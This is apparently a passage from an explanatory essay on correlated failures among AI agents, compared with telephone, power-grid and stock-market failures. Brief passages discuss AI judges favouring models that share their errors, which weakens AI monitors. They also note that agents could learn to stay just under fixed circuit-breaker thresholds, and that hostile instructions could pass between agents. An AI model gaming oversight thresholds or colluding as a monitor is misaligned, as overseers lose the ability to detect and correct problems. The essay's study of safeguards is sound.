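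In the summer of 1991, a similar fault hit telephone companies with different owners. The Los Angeles Times' *Phone Failure Prompts Calls for Regulations* reports that a failure in one part of the network spread to other parts at both Pacific Bell and Bell Atlantic, which were on opposite coasts. Time's *communications disconnected part 2* reports that investigators looked for what the affected areas had in common, and that a supplier, DSC Communications, then blamed flaws in its own software. The failures appeared on both coasts because the companies had bought the same product.

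### The arithmetic of a shared cause

A café might keep a second ordering agent in case the first one fails. Suppose each agent fails on 1 task in 100. If the causes are unrelated, both fail on 1 task in 10,000 (1/100 × 1/100).

If a fifth of each agent's failures come from a cause they share, such as a fault in the same underlying model, that cause stops both agents on 2 tasks in 1,000. Their separate failures also coincide on about 0.008 × 0.008 of tasks, or 6 in 100,000. In total, both fail on about 2 tasks in 1,000, about twenty times as often as two independent agents would.

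| Agents that must all fail | Failures per million tasks, unrelated causes | Failures per million tasks, a fifth from a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 100 | about 2,060 |
| 3 | 1 | about 2,000 |

A third agent makes total failure a hundred times rarer if the causes are unrelated, but hardly helps if the agents share a cause. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) develops the same point mathematically. Backups and better detection reduce the risk specific to each agent, but only changing the system's structure can lower the remaining risk from the shared model. The paper's numbers are illustrative, like the fifth used here, so the actual size of that remaining risk depends on how many errors real models share.

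### How often models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers that pairs of models gave to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. They considered only the questions that both models got wrong, because two good models will agree on most right answers anyway. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

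Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when different companies had built them on different designs. One pair, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same answer to more than 99.8 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no announced connection between the two. A café that buys its main agent and its backup from different companies may therefore get less variety than it expects.

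Random choice is a weak baseline, however, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) allowed for this with 38 models and ten sets of test questions. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how often two models that are both wrong pick the same answer, and counted only agreement beyond that. They scored the excess on a scale where 0 matches the estimate and 1 is the maximum. They also measured how alike two models' writing was by testing how much space compressing their texts together saved. The excess averaged 0.167 for the pairs that wrote most alike and 0.086 for those that wrote least alike.

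Models chosen to be dissimilar therefore had about half as much excess agreement, but still had some. The correction also excludes the mistakes that nearly every model makes, even though those could affect the most agents at once.

Models also share errors when there is no list of answers to choose from. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Under a standard formula, *n* equally accurate forecasters whose errors have a correlation of *r* are worth *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. Three forecasters are therefore worth about 1.2 independent ones at a correlation of 0.77 and 2.1 at 0.2. Some of the models' correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same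 direction. The figures for people come from earlier research, so the gap between models and people may partly reflect different questions.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for rough numerical estimates. The average errors of two models had a correlation of 0.83, or between 0.60 and 0.69 after adjustments for extreme quantities. Averaging the 15 models' answers did not reduce their shared bias, whereas independent biases would have shrunk almost fourfold. Models from the same family had no more similar errors than models from different families, contrary to Kim and colleagues' finding. For this kind of task, switching to another company's model might not do much to avoid the shared errors.

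### Letting one model check another

Companies increasingly use one model to check another's work, which is less useful if both make the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this with a score they call CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two models that each answer 90 per cent of four-option questions correctly will agree on about 81 per cent of them by chance. If they actually agree on 90 per cent, their CAPA score is 0.46. CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives to every option.

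Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models by accuracy and compared each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The more capable the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. In a separate test, nine models judged other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. All nine gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One Qwen judge passed 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers but only 67 per cent of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51 per cent to the smaller Qwen model's 41.

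Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents, when they tried to make software safer by having separate teams write the same program, running every version and taking the majority answer. In 1986 Knight and Leveson gave 27 programmers the same specification for a system that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The programs failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Human independence is therefore a weaker safeguard than the contrast with AI agents might suggest.

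Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI. They obtained 48 working programs from five coding-agent systems, in three programming languages, and ran each on a million test cases. Two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, whereas independent faults would have produced about 115 such failures. Many of the programs calculated the circle that passes through three points when they needed the smallest circle that contains them.

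Majority voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 cases for single programs to 131 for groups of three. The worst program failed on 10,469 cases and the worst group on 419. Voting worked well against a fault in only one program, but it could not correct a fault that two of the three shared.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Taking a majority vote among the programs gave only 43 or 44 per cent of the improvement it would have given if they had failed independently, and less than 30 per cent when all the programs came from one model. The programs failed together even more often on unusual inputs, such as the largest values a problem permitted. A backup may therefore be least independent in the rare conditions it is meant for.

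In this study, the stronger models had more distinctive failures than the weaker ones, the opposite of what Kim and Goel found. The difference may come from the task, since a program can go wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer. So it is unclear whether models' errors will become more alike as the models improve. But in all of these studies, models shared errors well above chance.

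### Algorithmic monoculture

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, studied what happens when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. They call this algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can destroy. Their main result is that a shared algorithm can make a group's decisions worse even when nothing unusual happens and the algorithm is better than the judgement it replaces.

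For example, two cafés might each be hiring a barista from a long list of applicants, only one of whom is excellent. A coin toss decides which café chooses first. Using their own judgement, each owner identifies the excellent applicant half the time, and the two owners' mistakes are independent. An algorithm ranks that applicant first 60 per cent of the time and second 12 per cent of the time.

| How the cafés choose | Chance that either hires the excellent applicant | Each café's own chance |
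|---|---|---|
| Both use their own judgement | 75% | 37.5% |
| One uses the algorithm | 80% | 45% with the algorithm, 35% without |
| Both use the algorithm | 72% | 36% |

Each café does better with the algorithm, whether the other café uses it (36 versus 35) or not (45 versus 37.5). Both therefore adopt it, and both end up worse off than if neither had (36 versus 37.5). The second café gains little from its turn, because it uses the same ranking that has just misled the first.

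The loss in this example is small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the maximum loss in such a hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there, but it does not settle the question for other kinds of market. Even a small average loss can fall unevenly. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a language model. Even when the firms used different models, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 per cent if the firms had chosen at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, but the rest had no second chance with a firm that judged differently.

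*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, extends this concern to agents, warning that those built on the same few general-purpose models may fail together. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that such agents may settle on the same strategy without any agreement between their owners. For example, if thousands of cafés' agents all stock up on coffee beans on the same morning, the price will jump even if each order would have been sensible on its own.

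*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) points out that research on monoculture has mostly used one-off tests, whereas agents in a market act on conditions that other agents have already changed. In the coffee market, the higher price could lead the agents to expect a shortage and buy still more. Their shared misjudgement would then also become a cascading failure, much as the shared fault did in AT&T's switches.

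### Three AI services fail on the same morning

On 3 September 2026 ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, which belong to competing companies, went down at the same time. *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) called this unusual, although outages of a single service are common. *Global AI Blackout* (Tiwari, 2026) reports that users in the United States filed more than 35,000 complaints about ChatGPT alone. *Vibe coders faced with frontier AI outage* (Lyon, 2026) reports that the outage affected fifteen OpenAI services and that Anthropic's status page listed its Mythos and Fable models as affected. *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down in confirmed outages* (Schoon, 2026) noted signs of recovery about forty minutes after first reporting the failure.

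Most agents in the AI Agent Index depended on three model companies, so outages like these can stop the agents of many firms that have never dealt with each other.

CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reports that the companies identified no common cause, so it is unclear whether the failures were a coincidence. If each service were down 1 per cent of the time, at unrelated moments, all three would be down together for a millionth of the time, or about 32 seconds a year. Chance alone would then produce a half-hour overlap about once in several decades.

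The overlap could be due to a hidden common supplier, heavy demand at the same busy hour, or customers leaving one failed service and overloading the next. In 1990, MCI and Sprint received a surge of calls from AT&T's customers. Suppose a model company that handles half of all agents' work fails, and its customers split evenly between two competitors that handle a quarter each. Each competitor's load would double. People take a while to try another service, but thousands of agents with an automatic backup could switch within the same minute. The backups that protect each café could then bring down the remaining suppliers, even though those suppliers have no link to the one that failed.

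Cutting the links between agents would not have kept any of these models running. Links can even help in such a failure, because a working agent could place orders for one that has failed. Preventing correlated failures therefore means looking at the common suppliers as well as the links.

### One good model or many poor ones

Sharing a supplier can still be the better choice if its model is much more reliable than the alternatives. For example, 1,000 cafés might be better off sharing one well-tested model than using 1,000 different, less reliable agents, even though those agents would fail independently.

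| | 1,000 different agents | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| How often a café's agent fails | 1 day in 100 | 1 day in 1,000 |
| Average failures per day, all cafés | 10 | 1 |
| Failures on the worst day in about three years | about 20 | 1,000 |

Each café has a tenth as many failures with the shared model, but all the cafés fail on the same day. If the roasters have enough staff to take 100 orders by telephone, they can easily cover the worst day when cafés use different agents. With the shared model, 900 cafés get no coffee on the one bad day. The shared model is still cheaper overall unless going without coffee costs a café more than 11 times as much as ordering by telephone. The shared model might well be better for coffee, and different agents better for hospital supplies or payments, where a missed order can be far worse than a delayed one.

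AT&T's record gives this objection some support. Burke stresses that such a collapse was rare on a network that normally ran very reliably. But the faulty software had also passed many layers of testing and had run through the busy Christmas season without trouble. Testing removes the faults that testers can reproduce, so the faults left in a well-tested system tend to appear only under rare conditions, such as two calls arriving within ten milliseconds. A long period without trouble is good evidence that a shared model seldom fails, but we can learn little from it about how many agents will fail when the model does.

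Firms that want variety can usually choose among several good models. In another of Kim and colleagues' hiring simulations, firms were best at recruiting strong applicants when each used one of the latest models from five companies. They did worse with models picked at random from a wider set, which were more varied but less accurate, and worst when they all used the same model. That single model was also picked at random, so the simulation does not test whether everyone should share the best one. The results do suggest that variety helps most among models that are already good.

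A café owner has little reason to pay for that variety, because each café gains by choosing the most reliable model. If all the neighbouring cafés use the same model, the harm falls mostly on the roasters, the roasters' other customers and the people who answer the telephones.

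## The Texas power grid, kept separate by choice

The contiguous United States has three main electricity grids. Two cover the eastern and western states, and the third serves only Texas. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) operates the Texas grid, which carries about 90 per cent of the state's electricity, according to Mondaq's *Texas and ERCOT*. Texas utilities could have fully joined it to a neighbouring grid decades ago, but they have kept it almost entirely separate since the Second World War, largely because of a 1935 federal law.

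### A law that made links costly

In the 1920s Texas utilities built lines across state borders, as utilities did elsewhere. Houston Lighting & Power connected to Gulf States Utilities, whose network ran into Louisiana, in 1927. In 1935 Congress gave a federal commission power over wholesale electricity sales between states. A utility that traded only within its own state stayed outside the commission's jurisdiction.

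*Connecting Past and Future* (Cohn, 2022) shows why avoiding federal oversight mattered to utilities. In 1962 a federally regulated company in Utah asked to raise its rates, and the state approved. The federal review then took another 25 months, cost the company $164,000 in lost revenue and expenses, and reached the same result. Texas utilities had even more to lose, because the state had no electricity regulator until 1975. A Connecticut utility also tried to avoid federal oversight, cutting nearly all its out-of-state links two days before one of the 1935 laws took effect.

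The law never prohibited Texas utilities from connecting to neighbouring states. When the commission waived the consequences of doing so during the Second World War, they connected to supply war industries, and stopped trading across the border after the war.

Historians disagree about how much the law explains. PolitiFact concluded that aversion to federal regulation drove the isolation, and quoted the lawyer Richard Cudahy, who wrote that the utilities had agreed among themselves to stay within Texas. Cohn could not find any such document, and notes that Cudahy had represented the other side in a lawsuit over the issue. In Cohn's account, each utility made a business decision, and trials of interstate trading in 1957 and 1968 had revealed serious reliability problems. The two explanations overlap, since avoiding the cost of regulation was itself a business reason. But if interstate links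 had promised large profits, the law might not have kept the utilities isolated.

### The Midnight Connection

Central and South West, a company that owned utilities in both Texas and Oklahoma, tried to end the separation. It risked having to sell some of its utilities unless it could show that they formed a single system. On the night of 4 May 1976, its West Texas subsidiary connected to its Oklahoma one and sent power across the border for a few hours (The Texas Tribune, 2011). Because the Texas utilities' lines were all joined, this put them all into interstate commerce. Houston Lighting & Power and another large utility disconnected from the rest of the Texas grid as soon as they found out.

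Their reaction helps explain why the separation lasted. A link made by one utility exposed all the others to regulation, so each had a reason to watch its neighbours and disconnect any that made such a link. A rule to keep AI agents apart would need someone with a similar motive to enforce it. It would also be harder to police, because an owner can link two agents by typing an instruction, and others may not notice.

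For the rest of 1976, part of the Texas grid ran synchronized with the eastern grid. Texas regulators found that power swung widely and took too long to settle after a fault, and the companies gave up in January 1977. An earlier attempt to join the eastern and western grids through four fairly small links was also unstable and ended in 1975 after eight years. So there were good engineering reasons to avoid a weak link between two very large systems.

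### Links that pass power but not every disturbance

The dispute ended with a different kind of link. On an ordinary grid, the current completes 60 cycles a second and all the generators turn in step. If a power station fails, the others slow slightly and power flows towards the affected area along every available line, whether or not anyone has arranged it.

A direct-current tie interrupts this. It converts one grid's alternating current to direct current, which has no rhythm to match, and then back to alternating current in time with the other grid. Operators decide in advance how much power will cross. Suppose Texas has scheduled an import of 300 megawatts (MW) and a large power station fails in Oklahoma. On an ordinary line the flow would change at once, but the tie goes on carrying 300 MW. If the neighbouring grid collapses altogether, Texas loses 300 MW, much as if one of its own power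 stations had shut down. The control system treats a scheduled import as a generator and an export as a customer's demand (ERCOT, 2026).

ERCOT's *Electricity Connection and Transfer* (2025) lists two ties to the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), a grid operator to the north, with a capacity of 820 MW, and two links to Mexico with a capacity of 400 MW. Four power stations near the border, with about 3,600 MW between them, can supply either Texas or a neighbouring grid but never both at once, so they multi-home without linking the grids. A café's agent could likewise use several marketplaces without linking them if it had to leave one, and erase what it had read there, before entering another.

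Federal regulators decided that the first ties did not bring the other Texas utilities under their control. They said the same in 2014 about Southern Spirit, a proposed direct-current line of up to 3,000 MW to the south-eastern states. But they refused a similar assurance to Tres Amigas, a planned hub that would have joined all three grids, because they thought it would in effect bring Texas into the interstate market (Levine, 2026, *How HVDC transmission can keep Texas independent and resilient*). A Texas regulator warned that any "commingling of power" with the rest of the country could have that effect (E&E News, *In Texas, specter of FERC jurisdiction stirs concern*).

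The legal boundary has therefore lasted about ninety years, but only with a wartime exception, a breach and a series of rulings on particular links. Permission alone has not been enough to get new links built. Southern Spirit was still being planned in 2025, and Cohn notes that it also needed approval in Louisiana and Mississippi and the cooperation of landowners along the route.

### August 2003: a fault spreads across linked grids

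The worst blackout in North American history shows what Texas avoided by staying separate. It began in Ohio, in the area of a utility called FirstEnergy. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) reconstructs the afternoon:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:15 | A computer model that the regional coordinator, MISO, uses to spot danger stops working properly. An analyst fixes the immediate problem, forgets to turn the automatic updates back on, and goes to lunch. |
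| 13:31 | A power station near Cleveland shuts down. |
| 14:14 | The alarm system in FirstEnergy's control room fails. |
| From 15:05 | Three of FirstEnergy's main lines fail after touching overgrown trees. |
| 15:46 | FirstEnergy and its neighbours have begun to realise the danger. Cutting off 1,500 MW of customers might have averted the blackout, but nobody does so. |
| 16:06 | Another main line, now badly overloaded, disconnects. |
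| 16:13 | More than 508 generating units at 265 power plants are down. |

When the last of these lines disconnected, its power moved to other lines and overloaded them. Automatic switches protect a line by disconnecting it when the current is high and the voltage is low, the usual signs of a short circuit. An overload can look the same, so the switches disconnected one working line after another, and each disconnection put more load on the rest. The blackout cut off 61,800 MW of supply and left about 50 million people without power, some for four days.

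People had an hour to act between the first line failure and the start of the cascade, and almost no time once it began. FirstEnergy's operators did not use that hour because their alarms had failed and they did not know the first line was down. A network of agents could likewise run slowly enough for people to step in and still fail because nobody can see what the agents are doing.

The cascade weakened with distance and stopped where denser networks absorbed the surges or where the lines between regions had disconnected. Québec, which borders the affected area, kept its power except in a small part connected to Ontario by ordinary lines. Direct-current ties protected the rest. The Task Force adds, however, that such ties cannot provide instant support when a power station fails.

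### February 2021: a separate grid runs short

That disadvantage hurt Texas during a winter storm in February 2021. Early on 15 February, power stations began to fail in large numbers, and ERCOT ordered utilities to cut off customers so that demand would not exceed supply. According to *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), an investigation by the federal energy regulator (FERC) and the body that sets reliability standards (NERC), more than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days. At least 210 people died, most of them from causes connected with the outages, such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning.

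The storm also hit neighbouring parts of the eastern grid. The closest comparison is with MISO South, the southern part of the area that MISO runs, because it lost nearly as large a share of its generating capacity:

| | Texas | MISO South |
|---|---|---|
| Average capacity unavailable over two days | 34,000 MW | 14,500 MW |
| As a share of record winter demand | 49% | 45% |
| Imports | Limited to 1,220 MW | Nearly 13,000 MW at the peak, into MISO as a whole |
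| Largest cut for lack of power | 20,000 MW | 700 MW |
| As a share of record winter demand | 29% | 2% |
| How long those cuts lasted | Nearly three days | 2 hours 41 minutes |

The table somewhat overstates how well MISO South did. Its operators also ordered cuts totalling 2,000 MW, at different times, because heavy imports and the loss of power stations were overloading lines. Some of the 13,000 MW went on to SPP, which cut at most 2,718 MW, for a little over four hours in all. Even so, the difference is so large that imports must explain much of it.

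### How much more links would have helped

If Southern Spirit had existed and delivered its full 3,000 MW, the largest cut would have fallen from 20,000 to 17,000 MW. Utilities try to share cuts by rotating them among neighbourhoods, but they cannot rotate circuits that serve hospitals or that they keep in reserve for automatic cuts. If they could have rotated 28,000 MW of demand, an illustrative figure, each neighbourhood would have been without power for about 15 hours a day instead of 17.

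To cover the whole shortfall, Texas would have needed neighbours with 20,000 MW to spare and additional import capacity about sixteen times what it already had. But the nearest grids were cutting off their own customers. SPP made its deepest cuts after MISO, whose lines were overloaded, reduced the power it was passing on. Texas would have had to import power from beyond the storm, over lines already strained by carrying 13,000 MW.

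Better protection against the cold at power stations would have dealt with the problem more directly. Across the region, freezing equipment caused 44 per cent of the failures at power stations and fuel problems caused 31 per cent, mostly because gas wells and processing plants had frozen or lost power. In 81 per cent of the freezing failures, the temperature was above the unit's stated design minimum.

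Part of the case for more links is that Texas narrowly avoided a blackout of its whole grid. At about 2 a.m. on 15 February, the grid's frequency stayed below 59.4 cycles a second for more than four minutes. If it had stayed there for nine minutes, about 17,000 MW of generators could have disconnected to prevent damage, which might have caused that blackout. Engineers would then have had to restart the grid with 28 generators designed for that purpose, 82 per cent of which had some kind of failure during the storm. Power from a neighbouring grid could have helped. FERC and NERC recommended that ERCOT study more links, taking into account that neighbouring grids might have emergencies at the same time.

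Separation could not protect Texas from a correlated failure like this one, and it made help harder to get.

### A model of two linked grids

Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011), in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, studied how many links between networks would be best, using a model that represents load as grains of sand. Grains fall at random on the points of a network. A point with three links can hold two grains. When a third arrives, the point topples and passes one grain to each neighbour, which may then topple too. A toppled point is left empty and can hold grains again. Each grain has a small chance of vanishing as it moves, so the load does not build up forever.

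The researchers simulated two networks of 2,000 points. Each point had three links within its own network, and some also had one link to the other network. They counted how often a cascade toppled more than half of one network. Such cascades became about 70 per cent less common as the share of points with an outside link rose from almost zero to 7.5 per cent, or 150 links. Above that share, they became more common again.

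A few links help because the other network usually absorbs the load it receives. In an isolated network, each toppling causes one more on average. When 7.5 per cent of points have outside links, each toppling causes an average of 0.981 more in its own network (1 − 0.075 ÷ 4) and 0.019 in the other. This small reduction compounds over the many rounds a large cascade needs. After 100 rounds, the expected number of topplings in the original network is 0.981 to the power of 100, or about 0.15, instead of 1, ignoring any load that comes back.

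With too many links, a lot of load does come back, and the other network's cascades get in more easily. Each new link also lets the points at its ends hold one more grain, so more load is available to feed a large cascade. The best number of links therefore depends on whose cascades the owner is trying to prevent:

| Aim | Best share of points with an outside link |
|---|---|
| Fewest small cascades in one's own network | None |
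| Fewest large cascades in one's own network, if the two are equal | About 7.5% |
| The same, for the weaker of two unequal networks | About 5% |
| The same, for the stronger one | About 30% |
| Smallest worst cascade across both networks together | None |

In the unequal case, the stronger network's points had four internal links and the weaker network's had three. Both networks share the same links between them, so the number of links can be best for at most one of them. If it is set at the best level for the stronger network, the weaker one has more large cascades, and those it receives are on average about 1.25 times as large as those it sends. Even for two equal networks, where 7.5 per cent is best for both, linking at that level makes the largest cascades across the pair somewhat bigger. Brummitt and colleagues found a similar conflict in data from two real grids in the south-eastern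 United States, which had eight links between them. The more heavily loaded grid would do better with more links and the other with fewer.

The model treats electrical load as grains of sand, but electricity follows physical laws that sand does not. The model also has no operators who cut off customers or open switches, and its grains fall independently, whereas a winter storm overloads both networks at once. Texas therefore can't use the model's figures to decide how many lines to build, but the explanation of why some links help and too many do harm is more likely to apply to real grids.

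### Passing on work and passing on mistakes

Some of what AI agents pass to each other behaves like load. If a roaster's agent has 50 orders too many and passes them to another roaster's agent, the first roaster has 50 fewer to fill, and the second may have room for them. For this kind of traffic, the model is an argument for some links between marketplaces. The receiving marketplace would need spare capacity, and there would have to be limits on how much work could arrive at once.

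A mistaken instruction or a false price spreads differently because the sender keeps it. An agent that passes a false price to ten others leaves eleven agents with the error. Spare capacity in a neighbouring system does not absorb it, so each new link gives it another way to spread unless the receiving agents check what they are told. Brummitt and colleagues contrast their result with earlier models in which a point fails when one it depends on fails, and every added link increases the risk. Those models are closer to the situation of a café's agent that cannot order anything unless another company's payment agent is working.

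Two more of the model's assumptions fit agents poorly. It assumes that all points have a similar number of links, but agents may gather around a hub, as they did on Moltbook. It also assumes that a point gains capacity with each new link, but an agent that gains a trading partner may not gain any computing power.

A controlled gateway could accept a limited number of orders and hold instructions until someone has checked them. It would help little if the agents on both sides ran on the same model and that model failed, just as Texas could get little power from neighboring grids because the cold had left them with little to send.

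## Proposals to keep AI agents partly separate

Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed boundaries for agent markets that would work a little like the Texas ties, letting trade through while holding back some of the trouble. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where agents trade with each other. Such an economy can arise by design or by accident. Its boundary can be sealed or open, depending on how far events inside affect the outside world and the reverse. Coffee could be traded in all four kinds:

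| | Sealed | Open |
|---|---|---|
| By design | Researchers let agents trade imaginary coffee for imaginary money | Agents trade real coffee on an exchange that limits what each can spend |
| By accident | Agents trade only with each other because ordinary shops cannot take their payments | Agents order from any shop and pay from their owners' accounts |

Tomašev and colleagues expect an open agent economy to emerge by accident unless somebody intervenes. Companies are deploying agents for their own reasons, and the protocols MCP and A2A make it easier to link them. A fully sealed market would be useless, because a café gains nothing from an agent that cannot order real coffee. An open economy also needs no plan, because agents would just be joining the existing economy.

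Keeping agents partly separate is a collective-action problem, because each company does better by opening up even if all of them would do better by holding back. Suppose ten marketplaces each choose between instant payment for agents and a one-hour delay. Each marketplace that drops the delay earns an extra $5 million a year, but failures then spread faster, which costs all ten marketplaces $1 million each. A marketplace therefore gains $4 million by dropping the delay, whatever the others do. If all ten drop it, each gains $5 million but loses $10 million, leaving it $5 million worse off than if they had all kept the delay.

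Texas utilities stayed separate by disconnecting from any neighbour that crossed the boundary. Marketplaces could try the same, but an agreement among competitors to slow payments might draw scrutiny from competition authorities. The argument also applies better to many small companies than to a few large ones. Amazon blocked Meta's agent without help from other companies, so a company with enough customers can close much of the boundary alone.

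"Virtual Agent Economies" proposes, among other measures, a separate currency for agents. If the agents' market crashed, the losses would be in tokens. People could also monitor the points where owners exchange tokens for ordinary money, though owners might still swap them privately. As well as stronger boundaries, Tomašev and colleagues want easier links between agents. They call for open standards because they fear that agents will otherwise end up on closed platforms.

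### Abilities that no single agent has

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) give another reason to watch the links between agents. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means one system that can do any task people routinely do. They argue that AGI might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents with complementary skills. For example, four agents could produce a financial analysis that none of them could produce alone: one finds a company's filings, another extracts the figures, a third writes code to analyse them, and a fourth coordinates the work and writes the report.

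Safety tests on individual agents would miss what the group can do, and there might be no clear moment when the group became dangerous. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for groups that regularly solve problems none of their members can solve alone, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. A group could also become dangerous suddenly if someone released a better coordinating program, because the agents would already have the skills.

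Part of the economic argument is out of date. It depended on the best general models costing too much for most tasks, which would leave room for many cheap specialists. General models have since become much more capable, and one company can run thousands of copies. A very capable group of agents may therefore belong to one company, and barriers between companies would not divide it. The point about testing still holds, because a thousand copies working together can do things that one copy cannot.

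"Distributional AGI Safety" proposes four layers of protection: market rules, minimum standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation. Layers work best together when they fail for different reasons, so AI monitors that run on the same model as the agents would add less protection than they seem to.

### Gateways between organisations

A gateway is a monitored point that agents must pass through to get from one organisation, or one part of a market, to another. It can stop a mistaken or hostile instruction from spreading. The roaster's gateway might accept only a customer number, a product, a weight, a price and a date, which would leave no field for a hidden instruction. It could also hold an order for 200 kilos from a café that had never bought more than 40.

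Reid and colleagues recommend fixed fields like these even between agents inside one company. They cite a study that traced about a third of failures in multi-agent systems to agents misunderstanding each other or failing to share information. But a gateway cannot catch an order that is wrong but looks normal.

Each organisation can enforce its own gateway, but only against agents it recognises. The café's agent could avoid the gateway by using the roaster's website as a person would. Reid and colleagues warn that a company may believe it governs every agent in its system even though a customer has started using an agent too.

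People could approve the important decisions, but they would soon fall behind. Checking 3,000 orders a day for ten seconds each would take one person more than eight hours. *Back to the Future*, a paper from the US government's standards agency, NIST, warns that constant requests train people to click "allow" without thinking. Attackers already exploit this habit by flooding people with login prompts until they accept one.

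### Limits on speed and spending

Limiting how fast agents interact keeps them connected but gives people back some of the time they need to step in. "Distributional AGI Safety" suggests a tiny tax on each exchange between agents. At a tenth of a cent per message, a café's agent that sends 40 messages to arrange an order would pay four cents, while an agent that checks 50 marketplaces every minute would send 72,000 messages a day and pay $72. The marketplaces would have to collect the tax. If it covered only messages between companies, firms could avoid it by doing more work with their own agents, so it might encourage the consolidation that others want to prevent.

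A spending limit protects most of an owner's money from an agent's mistakes, and a bank can enforce it. If the limit is $500 a day, a $340 coffee order goes through, but a mistaken order for $3,400 is blocked. The bank has to apply the limit to the owner's total spending across all agents, because the owner could otherwise get around it by splitting the $3,400 among seven agents.

Circuit breakers automatically slow or stop trading when activity looks dangerous. In "Distributional AGI Safety", Tomašev and colleagues propose that a mild alarm would raise the cost of trading or slow down particular agents, and a severe one would pause everything that was not essential. They expect agents to learn to stay just below any fixed threshold, so they would keep the thresholds hidden and change them. Stock exchanges publish their thresholds, and have used circuit breakers often enough to provide some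 evidence of how well they work.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. A joint report that September by two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, found that the fall began in futures contracts on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. These contracts trade in Chicago, and their price follows the index.

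| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:45 p.m. | The futures price falls by more than 5 per cent |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-speed trading firms trade more than 27,000 contracts, many of them with each other, but add only about 200 to their holdings |
| 2:45:28 | An automatic rule stops futures trading for five seconds |
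| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and starts to recover |
| About 2:45 to 3:00 p.m. | Some individual shares trade at a cent and others at $100,000 |
| About 3:00 p.m. | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

The selling program's speed limit was badly designed because it rose with trading volume. The program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. When the high-speed firms began passing contracts back and forth, volume rose and the program sold faster. It finished in about twenty minutes, whereas an earlier sale of the same size had taken more than five hours. A fixed limit of 500 contracts a minute would have spread the sale over two and a half hours. A limit on agents could fail in the same way if it rises with overall activity.

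The fall spread because some traders active in both markets bought the cheap futures in Chicago and sold the matching shares in New York. Agents could similarly carry a price shock between marketplaces that aren't directly linked.

The exact causes are still disputed. American prosecutors later blamed part of the pressure on a London trader, Navinder Sarao, who pleaded guilty in 2016 to placing orders he meant to cancel. "Virtual Agent Economies" attributes the crash to automated trading, but people chose the size of the sale and the rule that set its speed.

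### Do trading halts work?

The five-second halt is the best evidence for these proposals. It gave buyers time to return, and the futures price recovered as soon as trading resumed. But the halt applied only to futures, and many shares kept falling. Another rule would have halted the whole stock market if the Dow Jones index had fallen 10 per cent, but it fell just over 9 per cent. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent above or below their previous level.

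In June 2010 the SEC approved a five-minute pause for any S&P 500 share that moved 10 per cent within five minutes. The pause applied on every exchange, so traders could not move elsewhere. From 2013 it was replaced by a system that blocks trades outside a moving price band and pauses a share if its price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds. Regulators also lowered the thresholds for halting the whole market, which now stops for 15 minutes after a fall of 7 per cent, again at 13 per cent, and for the rest of the day at 20 per cent.

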